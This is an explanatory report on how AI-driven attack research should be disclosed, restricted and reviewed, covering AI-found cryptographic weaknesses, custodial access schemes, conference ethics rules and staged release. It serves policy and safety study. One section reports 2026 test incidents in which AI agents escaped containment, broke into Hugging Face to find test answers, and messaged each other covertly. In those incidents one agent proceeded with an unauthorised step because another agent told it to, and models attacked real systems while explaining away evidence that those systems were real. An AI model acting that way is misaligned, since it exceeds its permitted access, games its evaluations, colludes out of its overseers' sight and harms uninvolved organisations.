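Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) provided a second piece of evidence on 5 December, when they announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could too. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't calculate how far apart the discoveries were.

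Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may slow down someone who rents a leading model, but they don't affect downloaded models, and they may hinder honest cryptographers.

If AI can rebuild attacks as well as it found HAWK's weakness, researchers who withhold details can probably count on a delay of only a few months, which is how far downloadable models trail closed ones. The delay helps only if someone uses it to protect systems.

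### Publishing the attack on HAWK

Anthropic published the attack on the HAWK signature scheme in full, with demonstration code, on 28 July 2026. HAWK was then a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose signature schemes that can resist quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

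Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and sent it to NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were also weaker than their designers had thought, but still impractical to attack.

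The code was fairly safe to release because nobody was relying on HAWK. The competition existed to find flaws before anyone deployed the winners, and publishing the attack in full let any cryptographer check it. The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, though that would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

Anthropic added that researchers should consider what they would do if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects. It asked universities, governments and industry to help answer the question.

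### Restricting the December findings

Just over four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were dealing with weaknesses in cryptography already in use. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They describe the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics that have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public.

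Defenders such as banks can act on this announcement without knowing how the attack works, because they already have a replacement. NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics, and the companies report that the weaknesses do not affect these standards. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but they have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

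A bank whose encryption is vulnerable only has to change it. Operators of AI agents have no comparable replacement, and developers need actual attacks to test their defences, so withholding an attack hinders them more than it hinders the bank.

The companies also withheld information that the public could have used. They didn't name the affected algorithms or estimate how much computing an attack would need. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies issued a notice saying they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the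 two statements.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Bitcoin's owners, for example, could not find out whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind its signatures. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the joint statement and fell back by mid-afternoon.

The clearest account of the danger came from a journalist, VandeHei (2026), who wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Attackers could have used an official estimate of that computing power to decide how much to invest, but it would also have helped everyone else judge how urgently to respond. Researchers who withhold details of an AI attack can avoid some of this confusion by publishing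 its success rate and the kinds of system it works on.

### The request to pause research

The NSA reportedly wanted to go further and limit the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* account of 3 December, in which unnamed people said the agency had asked both companies to stop this work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA.

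Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by the next day. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 7 December, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was still considering limits.

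Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT.

Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries when defenders need time to assess a threat and respond to it, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because cryptography owes much of its strength to open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, as do the two AI companies that cited her.

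Her argument is persuasive for cryptography because the weaknesses existed before anyone looked for them, and a pause would leave them in place while other countries kept searching. It also implies that secrecy cannot last, which is a reason to make good use of the time while it does.

The argument is weaker for AI-driven worms. A team that builds one creates a new program that someone could steal. The Toronto researchers accepted this when they chose not to give their worm any way to hide. Self-copying prompts fall in between, since agents are already vulnerable to them but the prompt itself does not exist until someone writes it. Researchers can reasonably look for such weaknesses while declining to build the most dangerous version of an attack.

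### How controlled access works

Under controlled access, a custodian holds the withheld material and decides who may see it. A researcher applies and explains how they would use the material. The custodian checks the applicant's identity and purpose, and both parties sign terms that normally forbid passing the material on. The custodian should also log who receives each file and when, so that it can trace a leak and warn recipients if a file turns out to be more dangerous than it seemed. Both parties also need to know when the restrictions end.

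The most developed example for a published study comes from Microsoft. In late 2023, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop when they found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders failed to recognise them. Horvitz told the Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of redesigned versions of the poison ricin got through screening at two large manufacturers. All of this took place on computers, and nobody made the toxins.

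The team borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security. It worked confidentially with manufacturers and biosecurity organisations for ten months to improve the screening software and delayed public disclosure until the improvements were in wide use. *Science* published the study in October 2025.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to do with their data and code. Some wanted full transparency, while others urged restraint. The team decided to sort the material into tiers by hazard, from summaries at the lowest level, through sensitive technical data, to the critical software.

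The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the restricted material. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and can hand its role to another trusted organisation if it can no longer fulfil it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently.

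*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access. The journal's editors had asked for a system like this in 2011, when the government could only promise one. In its description, Microsoft specifies who qualifies for access and who decides, which were two of the questions raised in Geneva in 2012. It doesn't mention logging or explain who would be liable if an approved user leaked the data.

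### Whether the protein scheme has worked

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, give some evidence that the withheld data are useful to defenders. They tested whether four improved screening tools could recognise short fragments of 5,505 of the hazardous sequences from the first study, both redesigned and natural. Two tools reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), and the other two improved after being updated. They could not have run this test from a summary of the original results. They again placed their own data with IBBIS.

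But many of them had worked on the first study and did not need to apply as strangers. The test therefore doesn't show whether an unconnected researcher can get the data or how long that takes. Neither Microsoft's description nor the follow-up study gives the number of applications, approvals or refusals.

The custodian is also close to the authors. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, co-authored both studies, and Microsoft pays for the programme. This closeness is useful for judging what is dangerous, but less so for deciding on a request from someone who wants to prove the study wrong. A custodian for AI attacks should have at least some reviewers with no connection to the authors or their employer.

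Other parts of the protein work apply well to AI attacks. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a weakness in one screening tool often appears in others, much as the same injection may work on several companies' models. Their consortium, the SBRC, has prepared data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice, and its members have had to coordinate responses to two studies. It is now setting up a permanent working group so that researchers and toolmakers will not have to negotiate from the beginning each time.

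### Sharing early warnings, and the leaks

Security companies have shared dangerous details under agreement for much longer. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells selected security firms about flaws in its products shortly before the monthly patches come out, so the firms can prepare to block attacks. It sometimes includes proof-of-concept code. Microsoft excludes firms that make tools for attacking networks, and expects its partners to report back ten and thirty days after each release. Partners that don't meet its requirements can lose their membership.

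| | Protein data held by IBBIS | MAPP |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Data and software, sorted by hazard | Details of flaws, sometimes with code |
| Recipients | Researchers with a relevant purpose | Firms that sell defensive security products |
| Who decides | A committee of biosecurity experts | Microsoft |
| Checks on use | Agreements before access; no published account of later checks | Two reports after each monthly release |
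| Length of secrecy | Until the risk subsides, with no published date | From six hours to five days for most partners |

The programme has leaked at least once. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPtech, a Chinese security company, for disclosing a proof of concept, according to Red Hot Cyber. A second leak probably occurred in 2025, though nobody has publicly proved it. That July, attackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

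SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* cites Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, who said that the first notices went to partners two weeks before the patches and that attacks began on 7 July, the day before the patches were due. The timing fits a leak, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned of them another way.

Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme was the source. Microsoft then tightened the programme. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) explains that firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government now receive only a general written description, six hours before the patches. Most other partners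 now get between 24 hours and five days' notice, much less than the two weeks Childs described.

A leak from Microsoft's programme gives attackers a head start of days before a patch is available. A leaked self-copying prompt could stay useful to attackers for as long as people run agents that obey it. Those who hold the details of AI attacks should therefore admit fewer people than Microsoft does and share less with each.

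Sharing material with many recipients can make a leak likely even if each recipient is unlikely to leak it. If each one has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for ten recipients and 39 percent for fifty. Over three years, the chance for fifty recipients is 78 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real recipients differ, but a custodian who approves every respectable applicant should expect a leak eventually.

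### Running the attack without handing it over

A custodian can sometimes let researchers use withheld material without sending them a copy. AI companies already let selected outsiders use dangerous capabilities while keeping the model on their own servers. OpenAI, for example, planned to limit its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access to AI tools in biology.

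A developer could send a new defence against a self-propagating attack to the custodian, who would run the attack against it in isolation and report how often the defence failed. The developer would not see the attack. This arrangement would suit open-weight models especially well, because the custodian can run its own copy. It would not work for a model that exists only on a company's servers, since testing it means sending the attack to the company. The custodian would also need staff and computers for every request.

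### Who gets left out

Vetting is slow when few people do it. On 18 June 2026, PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned researchers applying for restricted data to expect significant delays because of staffing changes. Access has also been slow under a European law that lets researchers request internal data from large technology companies. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests since October 2025 and that none had yet obtained access, though an official said the process was improving. Similar delays would make access to an AI attack nearly useless, because the models it worked on may be out of date by the time a researcher receives the details.

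The requirements also favour large institutions. PhysioNet asks applicants for a reference and advises them to use an institutional email address, which an independent researcher may not have. NIH requires strict computer security from people who use its sensitive genetic data. Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that some researchers have resorted to workarounds. A rich university can probably meet such rules more easily than a small one.

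These examples mostly concern personal privacy, and a custodian of working attacks has good reason to be stricter. But independent researchers find many software flaws, and a scheme open only to famous laboratories would lose their help. Letting people submit defences for the custodian to test would reduce the problem, because they would not need to be trusted with the attack itself.

An NIH proposal from December 2025, highlighted by the open-access advocate Peter Suber, would block researchers from countries including China, Iran and Russia from accessing certain data. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy* describes objections from scientists who want the rules to depend on how sensitive the data are.

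Microsoft's limits apply in countries where firms must report vulnerabilities to their governments, according to a company spokesman quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. This test is narrower than one based on nationality and addresses a specific way that secrets can leak, but an honest Chinese firm can do nothing to have the limits eased.

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. If a custodian excludes those companies when sharing an attack's details, their next models may remain vulnerable, and people everywhere will download them. A custodian worried about leaks could still tell the companies that the attack works on their models, and test their proposed defences.

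Without formal norms on which information is hazardous enough to restrict, two custodians may also give the same applicant different answers. At a National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience called for "more formal norms" on this question. If custodians published their criteria and the number of applications received, refused and pending, outsiders could check whether decisions are inconsistent. NIH now sets transparency requirements for its own restricted databases.

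### When the secrecy ends

The secrecy in Microsoft's early-warning programme ends within days, when the patch comes out. IBBIS can release the protein data when the risk subsides, but Microsoft hasn't published a test for deciding when it has. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing the December findings. A custodian has little reason to end secrecy without being asked, since people may blame it for a release that goes wrong but will rarely notice the research that a restriction prevented.

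It would help to set a review date on which the withheld material would become public unless the custodian explained in writing why it was still dangerous. For an attack on a hosted agent, the custodian could rerun it on the models then in use and release the text if it nearly always failed. Open-weight models complicate this because old copies can remain vulnerable, so the custodian might have to renew the restriction on the working attack several times while releasing related data.

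The restriction should end early if someone else publishes the same details. Attackers would then have them, and the restriction would only delay defenders who kept to the agreement and waited for permission.

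## Who reviews an AI attack study before publication

Several people may be able to object to a study before it is published, but most of them review it for something other than the danger of the attack. Those who look most closely usually see the study after the experiment is over.

| Reviewer | What it examines | When | Can it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Risks to people who take part or whose data the study uses | Before the experiment | It can block research it covers, which may not include a contained worm |
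| Other university officials | Legal duties and the security of equipment | When researchers ask, or when a rule requires it | Depends on the university |
| Funder | Whether the project meets the conditions of the grant | Before it pays, and sometimes each year | It can withdraw money, but seldom controls the paper |
| Company | Risks to its products, its customers and its business | At any time | Yes, for work by its own staff |
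| Preprint server | Whether the paper looks like research and fits the subject | Just before posting | It can decline, but the authors can post elsewhere |
| Conference | Quality, ethics and notice to vendors | Usually months after the experiment | Only in its own proceedings |
| Government | Security, export and sanctions law | When it learns of the study | In some countries and some cases |

### What a human-subjects board covers

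Universities in many countries have boards that review research on people. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information, either by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Testing a worm on an isolated network of virtual machines involves no human subjects, so the researchers may not need approval from their institutional review board (IRB).

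If a study involved people, for instance by testing a self-copying prompt on volunteers' inboxes, the board would check that the volunteers had agreed to take part and that their messages were safe. But under the federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as research risks. That appears to exclude the main worry about publishing an attack, that someone will use it on people who never took part in the study.

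Boards can also miss harm to the people a study directly involves. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system without asking them first. The researchers said their board had decided that this was not human research, but the maintainers objected to being experimented on. A leading security conference had already accepted the paper for 2021. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, several of whom named this controversy as a reason conferences now take ethics more seriously.

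USENIX, which runs one of the top security conferences, tells authors that a board's approval is not enough, because boards are not expected to understand computer security or know its customs. Some researchers have no board to ask. The Toronto group consulted other university offices about its worm, but a team elsewhere might not know which office to approach, or might find that no office's staff considered it their responsibility.

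### Funders, companies and preprint servers

A funder can intervene before researchers build an attack, but the US rules that make grants conditional on a review of dangerous research cover only the life sciences.

A company can forbid its staff to publish, which gives it more power than any other reviewer in the table. It also has the most to gain from a favourable account of its own products. Outsiders can check such an account if the company lets them see its records. After models escaped from security tests in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

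METR could read material that nobody was ready to publish, and an outside reviewer of an unpublished attack would need the same access. But the companies invited METR in after something had gone wrong, and they agreed the terms themselves.

Preprint servers offer little protection, because their moderators check that a submission is research in the right subject but don't referee it. USENIX lets authors post a preprint, give talks and announce vulnerabilities during review. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also allows preprints but asks authors not to advertise their results widely. A conference may therefore reject a paper on ethical grounds after thousands of people have downloaded it.

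### What three conferences ask for

USENIX Security 2026 has the most detailed rules. Every paper needed an ethics appendix of up to a page, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. By default, authors had to list everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them, and separately justify doing the research and publishing it. According to the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research or publish it.

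USENIX also expects researchers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they find them. A team that has not done so before submitting must argue convincingly that waiting is better for the public. Either way, the team must state whom it told and what happened. For a flaw that affects many organisations, USENIX suggests reporting through a coordinator such as CISA. Using a coordinator suits a self-copying prompt that works on several companies' agents, and would have answered some questions the AgentWorm and Morris II papers leave open about who knew what and when.

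| | USENIX Security 2026 | IEEE S&P 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | A required appendix | A required field on the submission form, printed in accepted papers | A required checklist |
| Notice to vendors | On discovery, unless the authors justify a delay | By the deadline for answering reviewers, with rare exceptions | According to the system owner's disclosure procedure |
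| Sharing code | Required, with exemptions | Strongly encouraged | Encouraged |
| Who can reject on ethical grounds | The program chairs | The program chairs | The program committee |

IEEE S&P asks anyone who develops a new kind of attack to discuss whether and how people could use it for harm. Reviewers there can flag a paper for a research ethics committee, which may suggest that the chairs reject it but has no formal power to do so itself. According to Hantke and colleagues, one or two members of such a committee typically read a flagged paper and question its authors through the submission system. The committee may never see a paper if no reviewer notices a problem.

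NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a similar second round. In 2026 its ethics reviewers had two weeks in July to review the main batch of flagged papers, up to five each, and could recommend changes. NeurIPS (2026) says this process is not disciplinary or punitive. The program committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, though NeurIPS also reserves the right in its handbook to revoke a paper's publication status afterwards.

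These procedures are better suited to improving a paper than to containing an attack. At USENIX, authors waited about 14 weeks for a decision in each of the two 2026 cycles. Authors can ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until the first day of the conference, which could delay a paper from the earlier cycle by about half a year. But the embargo ends that day whether or not anyone has fixed the vulnerable systems.

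### The duty to share code

USENIX made sharing code compulsory, and under its *Ethics and open science policy* it can immediately reject a paper, even one it has conditionally accepted, if the authors don't comply. On its own, this rule would force the creators of a worm to publish it or give up their place in the proceedings.

Under an exemption in the 2026 rules, authors may withhold material "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed", as long as they explain why in another appendix. The separate USENIX instructions on research materials list zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no patch yet, as something authors might withhold, but authors must still release the rest. Researchers who built a worm could therefore withhold it and publish their test network and measurements.

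The wording assumes that somebody will eventually deploy a defence, so researchers who attack downloaded models would have to argue for a permanent exemption.

The 2026 rules also made it awkward to show code to reviewers in confidence, because USENIX accepted a paper on condition that anything its authors had supplied at submission stayed public. A careful team would therefore withhold its code, and reviewers would have to judge the attack without it.

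USENIX has changed its rules for 2027 so that authors can cite "adversarial risk" and give reviewers material that will never be public. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may open it. Reviewers could then check a claim that other readers have to take on trust. However, USENIX also forbids authors to track who opens their files, because tracking could reveal the reviewers' identities, and anyone who holds a dangerous program ought to keep that record. The conference could keep the log and hide it from the authors, or let reviewers watch the attack run on a machine that they cannot copy from.

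The same 2027 rules make the ethics appendix optional after only two years as a requirement, though USENIX still strongly encourages it and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. According to Hantke and colleagues, the requirement led to a rejection rate of more than 20 percent in its first cycle, mostly because authors had left the section out. Some of their interviewees feared that heavier rules would encourage authors to have a language model write the section.

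In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks authors to include enough information for others to reproduce their results, but also to release risky models with safeguards and follow responsible disclosure. The code doesn't explain which duty prevails when they conflict. In its handbook, NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code that runs and asks for a reason if it doesn't. Good reasons include needing special hardware or non-free software. The list is open-ended, so authors could cite the risk of misuse, but they can't be sure whether a reviewer will accept it.

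### Tests that escaped in 2026

Conference reviewers read a paper after the experiments are finished, too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory. Several serious accidents happened in the summer of 2026 during tests of how well AI models can hack. None of these tests was a study of a self-propagating attack, but all depended on the kind of containment that such a study needs.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the worst incident. Agents in a test environment meant to be closed got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of this. Agents that were supposed to work alone also found ways to leave each other messages. One hesitated because it recognised that its next step was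 unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May, a team noticed an agent posting messages and getting internet access it should not have had, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

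Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the connection was open, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

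Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In July, the company thought that the models had sincerely, and arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic published its first account quickly and in good faith, but a reviewer who relied on it would have underestimated the problem.

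The accident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents knew which networks they could attack, but nobody had explicitly told them how they could use the internet.

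### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It is moving risky work into more isolated environments, and it now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or tests. The company had such monitoring in July but was not using it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When one of the most severe alarms goes off, staff must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

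Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside security tests of unreleased models, and a shorter one in its own. A new monitor blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to accept several conditions:

- confirm that the environment is sealed before every evaluation;
- let the model try to get out first, under close supervision and without internet access;
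- make sure that the task can be solved;
- tell the model what it may and may not touch, as an instruction;
- watch the run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

The condition about solvable tasks comes from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

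A committee that only read the plans for these experiments would probably have approved most of them. Anthropic's plan would have described a network with no internet connection, because both the company and its partner believed it had none. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Review before an experiment therefore has to include inspecting the network itself, and somebody outside the team should be able to halt the work. The reviewers should also review the work again before a restart, which is when OpenAI lost its best chance to prevent the break-in.

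This is more urgent with a worm. When AISI discovered its problem, it stopped the tests and contained the activity in about an hour, but even switching off the laboratory would not have stopped copies of a worm that had already escaped.

### Proposals for a standing body

No standing body appears to review AI attack research across universities and companies. The nearest proposals come from computer security. Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees about merging the ethics committees of different conferences and adding outside experts. They recommend a shared steering effort for the whole field, and have started an open wiki on research ethics as a first step. They also point to a 2024 proposal by Dirksen and colleagues for "Federated Review Boards", which would examine studies at an early stage, and to registering studies before they begin, as medical researchers do.

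Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, want the field to agree on standards for offensive AI security research, including safe places to run experiments and procedures for running them. No conference has yet accepted their preprint, but its ethics analysis follows the USENIX 2026 format, so a conference's rules can influence a paper before it is accepted. After the summer's accidents, OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other companies to improve shared containment practices, but that effort does not cover what to publish.

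A standing body could do things that a conference can't. It could review a proposed worm before anyone built it, and ask whether a less dangerous version would answer the same question. Because it would review many studies, it could learn which containment measures fail and treat similar cases alike. It would also give researchers more stable rules. A team that planned a study under the USENIX rules for 2026 may submit it under those for 2027, which have different requirements for ethics statements and code.

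Reviewing AI studies quickly enough is difficult. The independent body planned for American biosecurity would have 90 days to review an ordinary case. If an AI review body took that long over the experiment and again over the manuscript, the model under test could be obsolete before the paper appeared. The AI body would have to review only the few studies that build something able to spread, and answer within weeks. It could do much of the early review while the team was still setting up its network.

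Few people know enough to do the work, and many of them know each other. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto project, is a program chair of IEEE S&P 2027 and also works at Google DeepMind. His roles don't imply anything improper, because the conference excludes chairs from decisions on papers where they have a conflict of interest. But a small review body would often need to exclude members in this way. Experts from AI companies might also want to delay a paper about their own product or hurry one about a competitor's. Engineers who specialise in isolating networks could judge containment without a stake in the result, and they would not need to see the attack's wording or code. Withholding those details would be safer, because a body that collected every unpublished attack would be an obvious target for thieves.

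National borders also complicate review. The Toronto paper's authors work at institutions in Canada and Britain and at a software company, and no single regulator covers them all. Sanctions would also limit an international review body. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported in March that NeurIPS had told authors it could not review or publish work by people representing organisations under American sanctions, which provoked a backlash among Chinese academics. A review body with the same restriction would exclude some of the researchers who build the most widely used open-weight models.

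None of these bodies could stop an author from posting a paper online. Conferences could give a review body some influence by refusing attack studies that were not submitted to it before the experiment, much as leading medical journals refuse clinical trials that were not registered in advance. Most academics would probably comply because they need publications for their careers. A company that publishes on its own website doesn't need a conference to accept its work, so it would submit a study for review only if it chose to or the law required it.

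A review body that couldn't block publication might still be worth having if it reviewed experiments before they were run. It could persuade a team to leave a dangerous feature out of its worm. It could also find a hidden connection between the team's network and the internet, which the team has good reason to want found.

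## A staged disclosure procedure for self-propagating attacks

After an experiment passes review and produces a working attack, the team still has to decide what to release, to whom and in what order. The closest precedent is AI companies' staged release of models since 2019.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Critics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract press coverage.

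The company seems to have settled on stages only after the announcement. MIT Technology Review reported that in May the company revised its position on withholding the full code and began to speak of a "staged release". It released a larger version that month, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

Between releases, OpenAI worked with outside partners and looked for misuse. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated the model, so the delay may not have protected much by then. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI finished the staged release anyway to give the field a complete test case.

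OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), described little evidence of misuse. This could be because the staged release worked or because few people wanted to misuse GPT-2, and we can't tell which from this case.

Staged release caught on, with mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

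By 2026, OpenAI was staging the release of its most dangerous capabilities by user instead of by model size. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to do this with Astra. In November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because attackers might use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI describes plans to widen access to trusted defenders.

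Staged disclosure of a self-propagating attack has to separate the parts of a study, such as its measurements and its code, and set who receives each one. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by size, starting with a small model and watching what people did with it. Staging by size doesn't suit a self-propagating attack because a researcher can't release a small outbreak to see what happens.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

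The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, drew on the GPT-2 release and on the H5N1 dispute. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

- researchers should report their contribution, its possible consequences and the computing power they used;
- researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work;
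- research leaders should review risks early, when a team is still forming its ideas;
- leaders should commend people who point out problems;
- conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences;
- conferences and journals should send risky papers to a separate panel of experts from several fields.

The last recommendation comes closest to a procedure for attacks. If a paper is good but dangerous, the panel should look for a way to publish it in some form, for instance by redacting it, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. According to a footnote, this could matter most for papers demonstrating attacks, where researchers need to warn others without giving malicious users an easy way to attack.

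Partnership on AI also anticipated that if such a panel judged papers by the risks their authors admit to, authors would learn to admit to fewer, so reviewers need other sources of information. It also recognized that a frank discussion of misuse could guide criminals, and the panel might have to redact that too.

Conferences have since adopted parts of this, including ethics statements and separate ethics reviews. The Partnership's influence on them is unclear, since NeurIPS had begun asking for impact statements in 2020. The Partnership also encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the American biosecurity board, and to sort research into risk levels. Neither idea has produced an established system for AI attack studies.

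### Proposals from 2026

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) discusses AI agents that break into computers, including those that researchers build to test defences. It suggests review boards with a specific duty to consider, before publication, whether a new capability will spread to people who would misuse it. It also proposes keeping attack components behind controlled access. Authors would submit a structured assessment with each paper, covering how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether a release can be reversed, and how easily others could deploy the result.

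Happe and colleagues also point out that when an agent chooses its own way into each machine, its developers have no particular vendor to warn privately. The Toronto team faced this problem.

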